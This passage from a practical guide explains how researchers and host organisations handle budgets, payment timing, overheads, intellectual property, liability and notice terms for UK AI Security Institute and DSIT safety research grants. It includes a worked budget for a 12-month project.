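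The Foresight Institute covers a narrower range of work than AISI: security technologies, automated research and forecasting, safety among multiple AI systems, and neurotechnology. In 2025 it warned that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. By 2026 it was advertising AI for Science & Safety Nodes, a programme that offers funding along with workspace and computing in San Francisco or Berlin. Applicants should check which terms now apply. Anyone paid directly should set money aside for tax, because no employer will deduct it.

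## Agreeing the budget, contract and payments with a host

A host that likes a project still has to let the researcher apply in its name, approve a budget, sign the grant agreement and pay for the work before AISI reimburses the cost. Paying upfront is the step small organisations are most likely to struggle with, so a researcher should raise it in the first conversation.

### From permission to signature

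AISI does not seem to have asked Alignment Project applicants to prove that they had authority to apply in their organisation's name, so an email from a head of department or a charity's director would probably have been enough. Signing the grant agreement takes more formal authority. DSIT's published model agreement for the Alignment Project grants that it funds itself requires evidence that the signatory can bind the organisation, and the chief finance officer or an authorised deputy must sign the form with the bank details. A professor who can give permission to apply often can't sign the agreement or the form. Other backers may use different terms.

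The AI Security Institute planned the 2025 round as follows.

| Date in 2025 | Step | What the host had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Deadline for expressions of interest | Let the researcher apply in its name |
| 17 September | AISI tells applicants whether they are on the shortlist | Start work on a detailed budget |
| 15 October | Deadline for full applications | Agree the salary, other costs and overheads |
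| 5 to 19 November | Funding decisions | Prepare to hire |
| Within two weeks of receiving the agreement | Signature | Review and sign it |
| Ideally within two weeks of signing | Project starts | Employ the researcher and start paying the bills |

A researcher who began looking for a host when the call opened on 30 July had six weeks to get permission and 11 weeks to get an approved budget. A rough budget was enough in September because applicants could revise it later. A research office that needed two weeks to check the full budget had to receive a draft by 1 October, two weeks after the shortlist. A host that first looked at the overhead rules in October might have pulled out when it was too late for the researcher to find another.

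For the systemic grants, the AI Safety Institute told applicants by mid-December 2024 whether they had reached the final panel and required a detailed budget by 9 January, so hosts had to work out their costs over Christmas.

### When the money arrives

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first planned to pay Challenge Fund grants only at the end of each project, but later switched to monthly payments in arrears. The Alignment Project used monthly payments from the start. Under both programmes, AISI would consider one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. The Challenge Fund's terms on AISI's *Grants* page also require the grant agreement to record this payment.

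Under the model agreement, DSIT pays monthly in arrears and reimburses only what the host has already paid, so the host may have to cover two months of costs or more before the first payment arrives. The host must send its claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. For a project that began on 1 March 2026, the host could have sent the March claim as late as 16 April. Even if DSIT approved it that day, the money might not have arrived until 16 May, after the host had paid for both March and April. The agreement sets no deadline for approval, so a delay could leave the host paying for May as well.

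### A worked example

This budget would pay for one researcher in the UK for 12 months.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary | £50,000 |
| Employer's National Insurance | £6,750 |
| Employer's pension contribution | £1,313 |
| Computing | £20,000 |
| Travel | £3,000 |
| Overheads at 10% of the costs above | £8,106 |
| Total | £89,169 |

Employers pay National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% on earnings above £5,000 a year, according to HMRC's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*. A small host might owe nothing, because eligible employers can take up to £10,500 a year off their total bill. It should then leave the £6,750 out of the budget, since it can claim only what it pays. The pension figure assumes the legal minimum of 3% on earnings above £6,240, but a university would usually pay much more.

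The project costs about £7,400 a month. If the host pays for two months before the first payment arrives, it advances about £14,900. It doesn't get all of this back until after the project ends, because new bills arrive as AISI pays the old ones. Under the Challenge Fund's original terms, the host would have advanced the whole £89,200. A university can easily advance £14,900, but a charity with £20,000 in the bank would be committing three-quarters of its money to one project.

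Shorter projects are no easier for the host to finance. The AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly. At the same monthly cost, a six-month grant would be worth about £44,600, and the host would still have to advance £14,900, a third of the total.

Computing credits, which the Alignment Project offered alongside cash, can reduce the advance. If credits replaced the £20,000 for computing in this example, the advance would fall to about £11,200. A host that needs payment in advance should ask for it while preparing the full application. Borrowing is harder, because DSIT must consent in writing before a host borrows in connection with the grant, and AISI's list of eligible costs has no category for interest.

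The host also bears the cost when a researcher is ill, because AISI pays only for time spent directly on the project and does not allow a contingency budget, and HMRC does not refund statutory sick pay. HMRC does refund most or all of statutory maternity pay, plus a little extra for small employers.

### Overheads and a sponsor's fee

A fiscal sponsor's percentage fee looks much like the 10% in the example, but AISI doesn't accept that as a way of calculating overheads. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, a host can choose one of three methods:

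1. claim no overheads
2. claim 20% of its labour costs, with no further paperwork
3. calculate its overheads and let AISI review the figure

In the example, 20% of labour costs is £11,613, about £3,500 more than the host would get at 10% of direct costs, and would raise the whole budget to about £92,700. Most small hosts would do well to choose the 20% method.

A sponsor's fee therefore does not qualify as a separate cost, but the sponsor can agree to take the 20% allowance instead. On a £92,700 grant, the allowance would cover a fee of 10% but fall about £1,400 short of a fee of 14%. The shortfall grows when a project spends more on computing than on people. With £25,000 of labour and £55,000 of computing, the allowance is £5,000, while a 10% fee on the £85,000 total would be £8,500. The sponsor would have to waive the £3,500 difference, or the researcher would have to get it from another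 source.

The third method is unlikely to justify a flat fee. AISI gives little detail about it, but Innovate UK's *Costs guidance for non-academic organisations* offers the same three options and explains them at length. Innovate UK accepts calculated administrative overheads only if they result directly from the project and go beyond the organisation's "business as usual" costs. *Guidance note E overheads*, which covers a similar government grant, warns that the funder will reject requests above 20% that don't show this. A sponsor that charges every project the same percentage would struggle to show this, though AISI may be more lenient.

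Only the host can claim overheads. If a university holds the grant and pays a researcher through the researcher's own fiscal sponsor, AISI will not cover the sponsor's overheads. It also will not fund training or the costs of setting up a new organisation, including registration, legal fees, a bank account and a website. Researchers who form a company to hold their grant must pay the set-up costs themselves.

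Small hosts may overlook the cost of an audit. DSIT requires yearly assurance from an independent auditor that the host has spent the grant properly. It also requires audited accounts, which many small organisations do not otherwise need. The auditor's fee for certifying the grant is an eligible cost, so it should go in the budget.

### The 80% rule in the systemic grants

The Alignment Project paid 100% of eligible costs, but the systemic grants followed the standard terms of UKRI and Innovate UK. UKRI normally pays 80% of the full economic cost of research, including overheads. If the £89,200 in the example were the full economic cost, UKRI would pay about £71,400 and the host about £17,800, which, unlike the advance, it would never get back. A university can usually cover the gap from other income, and often has to cover more than a fifth. *Invisible Obligations* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles,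 2026) lists equipment and facilities, underestimated staff costs and inflation among the reasons universities recover less than the expected 80%. A small charity may have no other income to draw on, so an outsider should ask any host under these terms who will pay the remaining fifth.

Companies and charities might have come under Innovate UK's rules instead. Under *Project Setup for Successful Applicants* (2023), Innovate UK pays grants quarterly in arrears, so the host would have had to cover at least three months' costs upfront, or about £22,300 in the example. A founder whose tiny company has no payroll can currently claim at most £22 an hour for their own work, for up to 40 hours a week.

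The AI Safety Institute also made hosts cover any overspending and ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances. UKRI has since changed its general terms so that, from April 2026, it can reimburse some costs of adjustments for disabled staff who join after a grant starts. Hosts previously had to pay these costs.

### What to put in writing

The AI Security Institute said its funding agreement was "typically not negotiable", but researchers can still negotiate with the host. The best time is before the full application, while either side can withdraw. They need to settle at least intellectual property, publication, spending, liability, and what happens if the researcher leaves.

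Under the model agreement, the host owns the project's intellectual property. DSIT gets a permanent, free licence to use it in support of other projects, and can sell products that include it. The agreement protects earlier work that belongs to DSIT or the host, but it doesn't mention the researcher's, because the researcher is not a party. Someone who arrives with a half-finished software tool could leave without a clear right to go on developing it, and may only realise this when they try to release the code. It is safer for the researcher to list existing work at the start, keep ownership of it, and give the host a licence broad enough to meet its obligations to DSIT. The researcher should also ask for a permanent right to reuse whatever they create during the project. The systemic grants solved part of this problem by requiring hosts to release software under an open-source licence.

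The AI Security Institute (AISI) said that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and the funder, and that private investors might be more concerned about commercial secrets. Under the model agreement, publication costs are eligible. But information that the host and DSIT develop during the project is treated as confidential, and the host needs consent to disclose whatever belongs to DSIT. If an AISI researcher helped to develop a result, the host and DSIT might disagree about who owns it. A common warning sign is a draft paper that sits with the host or AISI for weeks while nobody says whether they are commenting on it or approving it. The researcher and host can avoid many of these problems by agreeing who must see a draft and how long they have to object, perhaps 30 days. They should then check those terms with AISI.

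The host's finance team controls the bank account, so even the lead researcher may have to wait for someone else to approve a purchase. If the researcher starts paying cloud computing bills with a personal card, the arrangement is already failing, because the host can't claim those costs until it has repaid the researcher. DSIT can refuse a claim that is late or incomplete. The written agreement should set an amount the researcher can spend without approval, and say who will prepare each month's claim and by when.

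The host must compensate DSIT, with no stated limit, for losses that result from the host's actions on the project, while DSIT's own liability is limited to paying the grant. DSIT can also demand back money it has already paid if, for example, it considers progress unsatisfactory, though it must give the host a chance to fix any problem that DSIT thinks can be fixed. A cautious host may try to pass these risks on to the researcher. Employers rarely recover such losses from employees, but a consultant's draft contract could include an unlimited promise to compensate the host. The consultant should ask to limit this promise to their fee and to have the host's insurance cover their work.

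A grant may end if the researcher changes host. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it would end the agreement if they moved to another university. The model agreement lets a host transfer the grant with DSIT's approval, so a transfer is worth asking about, but a researcher should not accept a new job on the assumption that the grant will move with them. The host may also be able to keep the grant and appoint someone else to run the project. Without a written agreement with the host, the researcher may find this out when they lose access to their data and code. That agreement should therefore say whether the host can continue the project without them and what they can take if they leave.

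Either DSIT or the host can end the grant with 30 working days' notice, about six weeks. If the researcher's employment contract requires three months' notice, the host might have to pay about seven weeks of salary and payroll costs itself, roughly £7,800 in the example. If the contract is fixed-term and has no notice clause, the host could have to pay far more, because it might owe the salary for the rest of the term. DSIT will not pay for redundancies, so a small host will probably want the contract's notice period to match the grant's. The researcher would then have only six weeks to find other work, and might reasonably ask for a higher salary in return.
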